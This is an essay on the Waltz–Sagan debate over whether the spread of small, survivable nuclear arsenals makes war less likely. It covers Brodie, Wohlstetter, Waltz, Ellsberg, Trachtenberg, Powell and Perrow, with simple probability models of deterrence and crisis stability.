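# The Waltz–Sagan debate on whether the spread of small, survivable arsenals makes war less likely

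## Deterrence and second-strike forces before 1981

The Waltz–Sagan debate in international relations, named after the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, is about whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more states makes war less likely. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that even a few nuclear weapons make war against their owner irrational if they could survive an attack, so their slow spread should make relations between states more stable. Sagan replied that the organizations that run the weapons have biases, routines and accidents that can defeat the interests of the states they serve. Those who share Waltz's expectation are called proliferation optimists, and those who expect the spread to raise the risk of war are called pessimists.

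A state with ten warheads hidden at ten sites faces a rival with thousands. The rival can destroy it many times over, while the small state can at most ruin a few of the rival's cities, and only if some of its warheads survive a first strike. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each warhead, and each success is independent of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so at least one warhead would probably survive to threaten a city. At 99 per cent for each warhead, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent. Assuming independence can also overstate the chance that a warhead survives, because a single spy with a list of the sites could give away all ten. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how likely the attacker is to succeed, and about what might happen to the ten warheads in peacetime.

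### Defence, deterrence and the first strike

The ten warheads, aimed at the rival's cities, would deter an attack but could not defend against one. A defence dissuades an attacker by making the attack hard to carry out, as France hoped its Maginot Line of fortifications would do against Germany. Deterrence works by making the attacker fear that, although the attack may well succeed, the punishment afterwards will outweigh the gain. Waltz complained that people constantly confuse the two, for instance when they say that a strong defence in Europe will "deter" a Russian attack.

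A first strike opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation by the state that was attacked. A second-strike force can survive a first strike and then inflict severe damage on the attacker. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of the force remains usable to do this. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains that once both sides have such forces, neither can physically protect itself, and each has to rely on deterrence. The damage must be "unacceptable", meaning large enough to outweigh anything the attacker could gain, but how large that is remains disputed.

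A government starts a preventive war to attack a rival that is growing stronger before it becomes dangerous, and launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Leaders can plan a preventive war at leisure, judging trends over years, and perhaps before the rival has its first warhead, but they must decide whether to pre-empt within hours or minutes, based on signals that may be false. Either kind of attack may take the form of a disarming strike, which is meant to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

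Vulnerable weapons give governments a reason to attack even when both would prefer peace. If each side could destroy the other's force in one surprise attack, each knows that its own weapons are useful only if it fires first, and that the other side knows this too. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, compared this position to a gun duel in the old West, where the man who delays is unlikely to survive. A government with a survivable force can wait out an ambiguous warning because its weapons would survive an attack, and its enemy gains nothing by hurrying. Wohlstetter also noted that governments that do not have to fire quickly can take precautions against firing by mistake.

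Even when both sides have secure forces, it is not obvious why an opponent would believe a nuclear threat if carrying it out would destroy the state that made it. Powell sets out the answer given by the American strategist Thomas Schelling. A government cannot credibly threaten deliberate suicide, but it can take steps in a crisis that raise the chance of events getting out of control. Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept in order to prevail. If both sides know which has more resolve, the less resolute side gives way at the start and no crisis occurs. Crises occur when the sides are uncertain which has more resolve and each pushes on, believing the other will back down first. This argument makes it hard to treat accidents as a separate subject, because the possibility of losing control is a large part of what makes threats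 credible between states with secure forces.

### Brodie and the prospect of retaliation

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he had stopped working on sea power and started a book about nuclear strategy. Many scientists who had built the bomb thought it was a weapon for aggressors. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most prominent of them, held that surprise and terror were part of its nature. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation, which Oppenheimer had assumed without saying so. An aggressor who loses his own cities hours or days after destroying the enemy's has gained very little from surprise.

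A crude inequality captures the reasoning. Let D be the damage that retaliation would do, q the attacker's estimate of the chance that it comes, and G what he stands to gain by attacking. Attack is a bad bargain whenever

q × D > G.

Brodie argued that atomic bombs would do so much damage that retaliation need not be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of retaliation was enough, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance. He also thought it mattered little if one side had more bombs. From this he drew his best-known conclusion, that the military's chief purpose had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

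Later writers often remember Brodie's confidence in deterrence and forget the conditions he attached to it. He wrote that a bomb which could be used without fear of substantial retaliation would clearly encourage aggression. He therefore wanted the retaliatory force kept apart from the rest of the country, on many widely separated reservations, with its bombs underground and its own communications network. He also wanted its commander to have enough authority to act once he was certain that atomic bombs were falling, in case the supreme command was already dead. Strategists now call this predelegation, which means authorizing lower commanders in advance to use weapons under set conditions. It makes retaliation more likely, and it also increases the number of people who can decide to use the weapons. Brodie also worried that war could still come if a reckless leader exploited other people's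 horror of the bomb, as Hitler had exploited the fear of war in the 1930s, to make one small gain after another.

### Wohlstetter and the delicate balance

By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many people in the West believed that the two arsenals were enough to rule out a general war. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that this belief was false and dangerous. The opponents he named included the British physicist Patrick Blackett and the French general Pierre Gallois, but not Bernard Brodie, whose concern for protecting nuclear forces from attack he largely shared. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, whose title echoes Wohlstetter's, call his paper arguably the most influential on nuclear strategy in the Cold War.

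Wohlstetter's test case was close to the one with ten hidden warheads. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, and a missile for each, against an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that aggression would still tempt only "an insane adventurer". Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

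He did not show his calculation, but it is easy to see why the number is so small. Ten thousand missiles against ten shelters is a thousand missiles each. If every missile has an independent chance p of destroying its target, the bomber survives with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is one in a million when p is only about 1.4 per cent. An attacker can therefore succeed with very poor missiles if it has enough of them and knows where to aim. Waltz later based much of his case on the difference between weapons like Rovere's bombers, which stand at places the enemy can target, and warheads that the enemy cannot find.

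Survival was in any case only one obstacle. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a force must clear to strike second:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without too many false alarms or accidents;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
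- destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A force must clear all six of these hurdles to be of any use. A weapon with a four-in-five chance at each of the last five would clear all five only about one time in three. Measures that help at one hurdle also tend to hurt at another. Missile submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Dispersing bombers cost far more than adding missiles to attack them. A single missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy a squadron costing perhaps half a billion over five years, and even allowing for misses, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

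These objections all concern q in the inequality, but Wohlstetter also challenged the other two terms. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so D would have to be very large to count as unprecedented, and shelters could reduce it. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Killing the same share would take about 60 weapons if the city had shelters built to resist a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, and perhaps more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. On those figures, ten warheads might kill half the people of two unsheltered cities that size, but they would be a minor threat to a country that had built such shelters.

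A potential attacker compares the risks of war with what he expects to happen if he holds back, which may not be peace. Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders facing defeat in a war on their borders, revolt in the satellite states, or what they believed was an imminent American attack. Striking first might then look like the smaller risk, even to rational leaders. For the same reason, he distrusted the reassuring view that small wars were likely and a general war improbable. He objected that the two probabilities are not independent, since a limited war between major powers makes a general one more likely. Later strategists would speak of the stability–instability paradox, the idea that safety from all-out nuclear war can make smaller wars more likely.

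Wohlstetter also saw that keeping weapons on alert, dispersing them and moving them around all make a deliberate attack less attractive but raise the risk of an unintended war. Some procedures ease this trade-off. The US Air Force had recently adopted a "fail-safe" rule under which bombers that took off on a doubtful warning turned back unless they received an order to continue. If crews had instead flown on unless recalled, a broken radio could have started a war. But Wohlstetter did not believe that any procedure removed the danger, and he expected it to grow as weapons spread to more countries, each interpreting ambiguous signals for itself.

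Wohlstetter thought a protected force was stabilizing and worth its price. He doubted only that it would be cheap, especially for small states. He accepted that a minor power could deter with less retaliation than a superpower needed, but it had less money and was usually closer to its enemy. Gallois had claimed that a small number of bombs and carriers would suffice. Wohlstetter pointed out that Gallois's own example gave the defender some 400 underground launching sites and still overstated how many missiles an attacker would need.

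The superpowers eventually cleared Wohlstetter's hurdles, and this seems to be the result of following his advice rather than a refutation of his argument. Narang and Sagan accept that a disarming strike between the United States and the Soviet Union became practically impossible, but they attribute this to the size of the two forces and the enormous resources behind them. We can therefore infer rather little from the superpowers' success about a state that can afford only ten warheads.

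### The nuclear states in 1981 and 2026

The number of nuclear states in 1981 depends on whether one counts doubtful cases. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China were open about their weapons. Israel was not, and India had exploded a device in 1974 without building a declared arsenal. Waltz gave the total as seven "counting India and Israel", and elsewhere as "six or seven". The military historian van Creveld, in *More May Be Better*, counts five plus Israel. South Africa also had an undeclared, untested capability during the Cold War and later gave it up.

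Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) listed the same nine on 1 December 2026. Waltz thought it would be surprising if the number doubled within the 1980s, and he was right about the pace of the spread.

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States owned almost 86 per cent of the total. The other seven nuclear-armed states had roughly 1,700, of which China had about 620.

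### Waltz and Sagan

Waltz (1924–2013) was the leading structural realist, meaning he explained what states do mainly by their situation and much less by their leaders or domestic politics. The units of his theory are states living under anarchy, where no government stands above them and each must see to its own security. On this view, a new nuclear state should behave much as the old ones have, and it has every incentive to meet his three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, the force must not depend on hasty firing, and nobody must set it off by accident or without authority.

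Sagan, a professor at Stanford, uses organization theory to examine the bodies within a state that guard, move and launch its weapons. An air force, for example, may not do what is rational for its country. Sagan later drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems with little slack between their parts eventually produce serious accidents. In 1995, Waltz and Sagan published their cases together in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, summarizing them as "more may be better" and "more will be worse", respectively. Sagan has never denied that nuclear weapons make governments cautious. In 2022, he and Narang called deterrence a powerful but imperfect constraint on going to war, and said it was least dependable among new nuclear states with small arsenals.

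## Waltz's argument of 1981 that a few secure weapons prevent war

Waltz's essay, subtitled "More May Be Better", was number 171 of the Adelphi Papers, a series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Waltz wrote that most people reason that each new nuclear state adds to the chance that a weapon will go off, by design or by accident, and conclude that more is worse. He thought this reasoning identified what could go wrong but did little to establish how likely it was. He proposed to judge the likelihood from the structure of international politics and the record since 1945. No general war had broken out between major states in those 35 years, which he credited to the emergence of a world with only two great powers and the arrival of nuclear weapons. The two-power world ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so the case for the spread of nuclear weapons now rests on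 the effects of the weapons alone.

### Uncertain victory and uncertain survival

Governments often misjudge how a conventional war will go, but they can usually withstand the consequences. Leaders take the risk because defeat, if it comes, is distant and limited. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy win over Russia. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although they believed their forces were evenly matched. Japan planned in 1941 to seize resources, dig in behind a defensive perimeter and wait a year or two for the United States to tire. Waltz pointed out that this could work only if a series of possible but not very probable events all occurred.

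Waltz argued that a government facing a nuclear enemy is uncertain whether it will survive, not just whether it will win, as in a conventional war. Governments can easily become hopeful about victory on thin evidence, but hope about survival is harder to sustain because precise estimates of the enemy's force hardly matter. An enemy that can deliver ten warheads can wreck about ten cities, and war would be no more attractive if the number were two. From this Waltz derived the rule on which the rest of the essay depends, that a country can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks success is probable, but can sensibly attack a nuclear state only if it thinks success is assured.

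Waltz wrote that nuclear peace depends on rulers' aversion to catastrophic risks, not on their rationality, as critics often suppose. Idi Amin of Uganda, a favourite example of an irrational ruler, stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed that British troops might intervene. Waltz thought the prospect of nuclear retaliation would almost surely have deterred Hitler in the 1930s, but he found it easy to believe that in 1945, with enemy armies closing in, Hitler would have fired whatever nuclear weapons he had. He noted, however, that Hitler's subordinates had apparently ignored an order to begin gas warfare early that year and might also have ignored an order to launch them. More importantly, he argued, nobody would push a nuclear state to the point of decisive defeat. He accepted the implication that no one can demand unconditional surrender from a nuclear state, however it has behaved.

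### What a small force needs

Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force: it must appear able to survive an attack, it must not need to fire early in response to what may be false alarms, and it must not be used by accident or without authorization. Survivability only has to be apparent because a bluff the attacker believes deters him as well as a real missile would. The second requirement rules out meeting the first by launching everything as soon as radar shows something coming. Sagan later drew up his own version of the list and doubted that military organizations would satisfy it.

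Waltz thought that even poor states could meet all three. Warheads are fairly small and light, so they are easy to hide and move. People worried that terrorists might hide a stolen bomb, and Waltz asked why a state could not do the same. A state without good missiles could send a bomb by truck from a neighbouring country, or attack a port from a small boat offshore. He suggested that a lesser nuclear state might deploy "ten real weapons and ten dummies" and let other countries infer that it had more. An attacker who has found all twenty sites but can hit only ten, and cannot tell the weapons from the dummies, has one chance in 184,756 of picking the right ten. If he can hit all twenty, the dummies are useless, but the rumour of further warheads still has some value.

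Waltz argued that to attack a small arsenal with confidence, an attacker would have to know for certain that the warheads were few, exactly how many there were and where, and that nobody would move or fire them first. He noted that in 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying the rest. He also doubted that rivals could usefully destroy a nuclear programme at an early stage, although Israel had just bombed Iraq's reactor in June 1981.

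Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, had held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of its population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called American estimates of this sort absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons if two of them might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. His main example of a weak state deterring a strong one was China. An analyst writing under the name Justin Galen had estimated in 1979 that China had between 120 and 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz answered that virtually all was not good enough, because no objective was worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk. This argument is persuasive about China, but China had 200 or more weapons, so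 its case is weak evidence about whether ten would have been enough.

### Credibility, arms races and the pace of the spread

An attacker might still doubt that the victim would retaliate, since destroying the attacker's cities would not bring back the victim's own and may provoke another salvo. Waltz replied, as Brodie had, that retaliation need not be certain to deter. He also argued, against the usual view, that weak states can make their threats credible more easily than strong ones. The United States had to persuade Moscow that it would risk its own cities for Western Europe, whereas a small state threatens retaliation only on its own behalf. Since a small state could lose everything in a short conventional war, its enemies can easily believe that it would use the bomb in desperation.

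This reasoning limits what a small force can protect. "Where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run," Waltz wrote, and he thought Arab states might attack land that Israel occupied even if Israel admitted having nuclear weapons. He also considered the weapons poor instruments of blackmail. American threats may have worked in 1946, when no other country had the bomb, and in Korea in 1953, after the United States had committed troops and suffered losses. But nobody would believe an Arab state that threatened to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank, because carrying out the threat would endanger that state.

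Nuclear arms races should also become pointless, because a force meant for punishment does not have to match the enemy's, as a force meant for fighting does. If a state can do unacceptable damage after the worst attack its rival can mount, further warheads on either side change nothing. Waltz expected poor states to appreciate this sooner than the superpowers had, and to save money on conventional arms as well. He stated that the argument holds only if no state has a disarming strike within reach. If one does, a force that is sufficient this year may be insufficient in five years, and its owner has a good reason to build more.

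If deterrence failed, Waltz expected "a few judiciously delivered warheads" to sober everyone involved and quickly de-escalate the fighting. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) again rejected the belief that a breakdown in deterrence would mean Armageddon. This seems to me the least supported part of his case, because no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes.

Waltz concluded that gradual spread is better than either no spread or rapid spread. He wrote that slow spread gives states time to learn to live with the weapons and to understand the limits they place on behaviour. He wanted the United States to stop opposing every new programme on principle and instead judge each case by its effect on regional peace, though he did not want it to give other states nuclear weapons.

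Waltz's condition that nuclear weapons spread slowly fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because if any ruler can grasp that he might lose a city, it is not obvious what takes years to learn. A better reason for slow spread is that, as Waltz notes, every nuclear state goes through a period when its force is crude. Suppose this period lasts ten years. If one state joins every five years, the average rate up to 1981, about two states will be in the crude stage at any time, compared with ten if one joins every year. Since 1981 the total has risen only from seven to nine, with Pakistan and North Korea, so rapid spread has never been tested.

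### The arithmetic of ten warheads

Waltz gave no formula, but it is easy to write one for his rule. Let G be what the attacker gains if no retaliation comes, L his net loss if it does come, and s the chance that at least one warhead survives and arrives. Attack pays only if

(1 − s) × G > s × L.

Retaliation therefore deters whenever s is above G/(G + L). (If L is the damage D minus the gain G, this is the same condition as q × D > G, which expressed Brodie's reasoning.) When the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. On these numbers, Waltz's demand that success be "assured" means that the attacker must be 99 per cent confident of success.

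Ten hidden warheads deter well by this standard. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the Tactical Air Command's figure for Cuba, then s, the chance that at least one survives, is about 65 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, s is 9.6 per cent, nearly ten times the threshold. It falls to 1.0 per cent, where attacking and holding back come out about equal, only when the attacker's chance of destroying each warhead reaches 99.9 per cent.

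The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the gain is a tenth of the loss instead of a hundredth, the threshold rises to 9 per cent, and an attacker who is 99 per cent effective is close to breaking even. Warheads that survive may also fail to arrive. If missile defences stop nine out of ten warheads that survive a 90 per cent effective strike, each of the original ten has one chance in a hundred of landing, and s drops from 65 to 9.6 per cent. An attacker can thus match the effect of a 99 per cent effective strike by combining two less demanding capabilities.

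The assumption of independence is the weakest part, because a spy's list of the sites would be a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several safeguards at once. After such a leak, only the chance that the list is out of date, incomplete or planted protects the warheads. If each warhead independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed, going from ten warheads to twenty doubles s to 2.0 per cent, but the increase does not help if a leak exposes all twenty sites.

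The average probability of survival hides this danger. If the chance of such a leak is one in twenty, the probability that at least one warhead survives, averaged over both possibilities, is still about 62 per cent. But the attacker knows whether he has the list. If he does, and is more than 99 per cent sure of it and of his missiles, the ten warheads no longer deter him, though the defender may still believe they are safe.

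Waltz could answer that no spy's list deserves that much confidence, and that a government would be mad to risk its cities on one. This is reasonable for cautious governments, but the s in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, and a government that badly wants to strike may treat 95 per cent as good enough.

### When waiting may mean suffering the first blow

So far the attacker has been choosing between war and peace. In a crisis he may think that the enemy is about to strike, and then holding back no longer guarantees peace. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, worked out how this changes the choice. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave each superpower two options, to strike or to wait, and asked how likely an enemy attack would have to be for the two to look equally good. He called this probability the critical risk:

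critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of suffering the first strike).

A government whose fear of attack exceeds the critical risk prefers to strike, even if it expects to lose heavily by doing so.

In the earlier example of ten warheads, we can set the value of the absence of war at zero, the attacker's gain at 1 and his loss from retaliation at 100. If he waits and the enemy strikes first, he might also lose 100, but he would probably lose more because all ten warheads would be coming instead of one or two survivors. The last column of the table therefore puts that loss at 500.

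| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that at least one survives | Critical risk if the enemy's first strike costs 100 | Critical risk if it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 65% | 13% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the middle row, the chance of retaliation is nearly ten times what would deter an attack in peacetime. Yet in a crisis the attacker would strike if he put the chance of an enemy attack at just 2 per cent. The enemy can work this out too, so it has reason to fear an attack and perhaps to strike first. Ellsberg thought this mutual fear mattered most when the critical risk was low on both sides.

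Ellsberg also showed how extra weapons can make matters worse. Unprotected, slow-to-launch American missiles in Europe would hardly survive a Soviet surprise attack, so they would add little to retaliation. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, which would lower the critical risk, the level of fear at which Soviet leaders would prefer to strike first. Submarines and mobile missiles raise the critical risk. If they are good enough, Ellsberg noted, it reaches 100 per cent, and a government would rather wait even if it were certain that an attack was coming. This supports Waltz's emphasis on survival over numbers, but it also shows how much his argument depends on forces being secure rather than merely hard to find.

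Waltz was dismissive of crisis scenarios. He responded to Wohlstetter's picture of desperate Soviet leaders by asking how defeat in a peripheral war could be disastrous, and how a nuclear strike on a superpower would save a failing regime. He conceded that it was not silly to think the Soviet Union might strike because it believed an American attack was imminent, but he argued that the United States would see this danger and take care not to provoke a strike. In Ellsberg's terms, each side can reduce the other's fear and has a strong reason to do so.

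Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) gives this argument some theoretical support. It studies games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and identifies four general conditions that ensure stability. A first-strike advantage therefore does not necessarily make a crisis unstable. Waltz's argument is less convincing when a precaution resembles a threat. For example, a small state that scatters its warheads to protect them may look like it is preparing to fire them.

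*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. Waltz's argument fits best where that incentive is weak and control is good. His critics have asked whether even secure forces on both sides would be enough to keep the peace.

### Trachtenberg's objection

In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, his National Interest review of the 2002 edition of Waltz and Sagan's book, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found it odd that Sagan's objections were about vulnerable forces, accidents and bad management. If states could fix these problems, Sagan's case would seem to fail, and Waltz would be right that a nuclear world is safer. Trachtenberg therefore assumed that many countries had invulnerable forces, and asked how their political conflicts would unfold.

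Trachtenberg thought Waltz was wrong to picture an attacker and a defender. In 1939 neither Hitler nor Britain intended to start a war with the other. Each refused to give way over Poland and hoped that the other would. If both had owned nuclear weapons, it is unclear which of them would have been deterred. Each would have been more afraid of war, but would also have known that the other was afraid and tried to exploit it. A government that believed Waltz, and expected its rival to concede anything short of a vital interest, would have every reason to make demands. If both governments believed him, both would refuse to give way. Trachtenberg quotes Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, who warned in 1961 that persuading two sides that neither will fight is one of the quickest ways to get a nuclear war.

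Before nuclear weapons, the military balance roughly indicated which side would have to back down in a dispute. Waltz held that this balance matters little between states with secure nuclear forces. Trachtenberg concluded that nerve would decide disputes instead, so states would want a reputation for toughness and their rivals would have to become tougher too.

Waltz's essay suggests a reply. Waltz held that the "balance of resolve" is usually plain, because a country cares more about keeping its own territory than an attacker cares about taking it. He pointed to Berlin, where Soviet probes had been tentative and reversible. But this argument works only where both sides agree about who owns what. In cases like Poland in 1939, the two sides disagreed about whose interests should prevail, and Waltz had already said that deterrence does not cover shadowy claims. The reply protects his theory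 by narrowing it. The theory still covers attempts to conquer a nuclear state, but it leaves out many of the quarrels that have led to war.

Waltz and Trachtenberg also read the Cold War differently. Waltz saw the Cuban missile crisis as evidence of extreme caution. Trachtenberg objects that American leaders accepted the confrontation knowing that it could lead to general war. Without a settlement, he argues, they would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October 1962, even though they believed that some of the missiles there would be operational. He adds that Soviet policy hardened after the country's first nuclear test in 1949, although on Waltz's view it should have become more careful. Waltz has another explanation, at least for Korea, that also fits the timing: senior American officials had publicly left South Korea outside their defence perimeter before Moscow backed the North's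 attack.

The evidence from the 1950s is harder to reconcile with Waltz's argument. Trachtenberg cites Eisenhower's private remarks that in a European war the United States would have to use everything it had, and could not stop until it had finished off the enemy. Kennedy also assumed that a war in Europe would go nuclear. Waltz distinguished planning from deciding, and expected presidents to hold back when they had to decide. He may have been right, but Eisenhower and Kennedy were themselves presidents and were not speaking for effect.

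The Soviet Union of the early 1950s had the kind of small force that interested Waltz. According to Trachtenberg, it did not make the two sides equal. American leaders believed through most of Kennedy's presidency that they might escape heavy damage if they struck fast and hard enough, so they took a strong line in crises. He attributes the calm after 1963 to political understandings between the superpowers, and thinks that parity without them could have been very dangerous. A defender of Waltz can fairly say that the early Soviet force was not secure enough to meet his first requirement. But a superpower took more than a decade to make its force secure, which is hard to reconcile with Waltz's claim that nuclear forces can "easily be made sturdy".

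### Powell's auction of risk

Trachtenberg described crises between secure nuclear states as contests in risk-taking, a phrase he took from Schelling. Powell's model of brinkmanship makes the idea exact. Suppose that a government gains G if it prevails in a crisis, loses L if events run out of control, and pays C if it backs down. It will accept a risk r of disaster in order to prevail as long as

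(1 − r) × G − r × L ≥ −C.

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is (G + C)/(G + L), which Powell calls the government's resolve. When backing down involves no loss, C is zero and resolve is G/(G + L), the same threshold as in Waltz's argument. If L is 100 times G, this threshold is about 1 per cent. Waltz's argument shows that a higher risk is enough to deter the government, and Powell's shows that the same government will run any lower risk if doing so is sure to make the opponent yield. Backing down usually involves some loss, which raises resolve. If the government would lose territory or reputation worth 9 times G by retreating, its resolve rises to about 10 per cent.

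Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The danger rises as long as the crisis lasts, and the side willing to let it rise further wins. The loser has run the same risk as the winner by the time it quits, so a government that knows it will lose does not bid. Crises therefore occur only when the balance of resolve is unclear.

Governments in the model bid well below their limits because holding out longer improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In Powell's standard case, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of disaster of about 1.5 per cent. Twenty such crises would carry a combined risk of about 26 per cent. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, made a related point in Arms Control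 Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), where he called the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

Deterrence can fail even when leaders are not reckless. Waltz took Brodie's observation that governments facing awesome dangers behave "very carefully" as evidence that deterrence works. In Powell's model, governments are also very reluctant to raise the risk, but sometimes they are even more reluctant to back down. Powell therefore objects to Sagan's use of "rational deterrence theory" as a label for Waltz's optimism. A theory of deterrence between rational states should also explain why deterrence sometimes fails, and Powell's does so without assuming that organizations blunder.

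Powell also points out that Waltz's argument relies on some risk that the weapons will go off. This is in tension with Waltz's third requirement, because the better a state guards against accidental and unauthorized use, the less it can gain from a threat that leaves something to chance.

The two agree, though, on the survival of regimes. A small state's rulers will nearly always run greater risks to stay in power than the United States will run to remove them, and Powell expects a small arsenal to strongly inhibit any such attempt. Missile defences would not change this much unless they were close to flawless. They reduce the expected loss from a nuclear attack, and so raise the resolve of the state that has them. With L at 100 times G and no penalty for retreat, a defence that cut the expected loss by 95 per cent would raise resolve from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The defended state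 would then press harder in crises, and in Powell's model its chance of suffering a nuclear strike rises until the defence is very good. According to Arms Control Wonk, Waltz also considered such defences more dangerous than the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

The 2003 model leaves out conventional strength, which matters in real crises. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a trade-off between power and risk, and found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. This helps a small nuclear state defending something vital, but it predicts smaller attacks, not an end to them. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* likewise models states willing to fight a conventional war over an asset despite the risk of accidental escalation to a nuclear exchange.

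*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines when conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. One condition is that the challenger has a limited operation that can succeed while staying below the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. A state with ten secure warheads might therefore be safe from conquest but still have to give up an island or a strip of border territory.

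## Accident theory and the near misses Sagan uncovered, 1984 to 1993

The leaders in Powell's model choose how much risk of disaster to run, and Waltz expected governments to prevent nuclear accidents because they have every incentive to do so. Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a reason to doubt that incentives are enough. It grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later summary of his theory, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one alone, but the four interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and the rest might have melted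 too if a newcomer had not worked out the problem about two hours in. Perrow did not think the company had tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was more alarmed by the possibility that trying harder would only have delayed one.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily understand. A chemical plant becomes more complex in this sense when it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that there is little time to stop an error.

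Small failures are most dangerous in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because operators need time to work out what is happening and do not have it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, nobody can stop the water, but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. Perrow classed nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and military early-warning systems as both complex and tightly coupled. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in such systems, although they may be quite rare.

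The two properties also require opposite kinds of management. Fast, fixed processes need central control because only people at the top can see the whole system, but unexpected combinations of small failures need operators who are free to act on what they see. Perrow found no clear solution short of redesigning the system and accepting some loss of efficiency. Nuclear forces have this problem too, since a government must either keep the decision to fire at the top or delegate it in advance, as Brodie suggested.

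Perrow did not think most disasters were normal accidents. He blamed large, avoidable mistakes for Chernobyl, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle and the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. He also observed that most complex systems become simpler or looser over time, as air traffic control did when new rules kept aircraft further apart. Good management can therefore do much to prevent disasters, though Perrow wanted society to scale back, redesign or abandon the systems that could do the most harm.

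### The case for reliable organizations

A rival school, high-reliability theory, holds that well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of the book with Waltz, Sagan reduces the theory to three strategies: installing back-up safety devices, learning by trial and error, and using training and discipline to create a "culture of reliability". *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that such organizations should learn from near misses as well as accidents, and practise imagining how they might fail.

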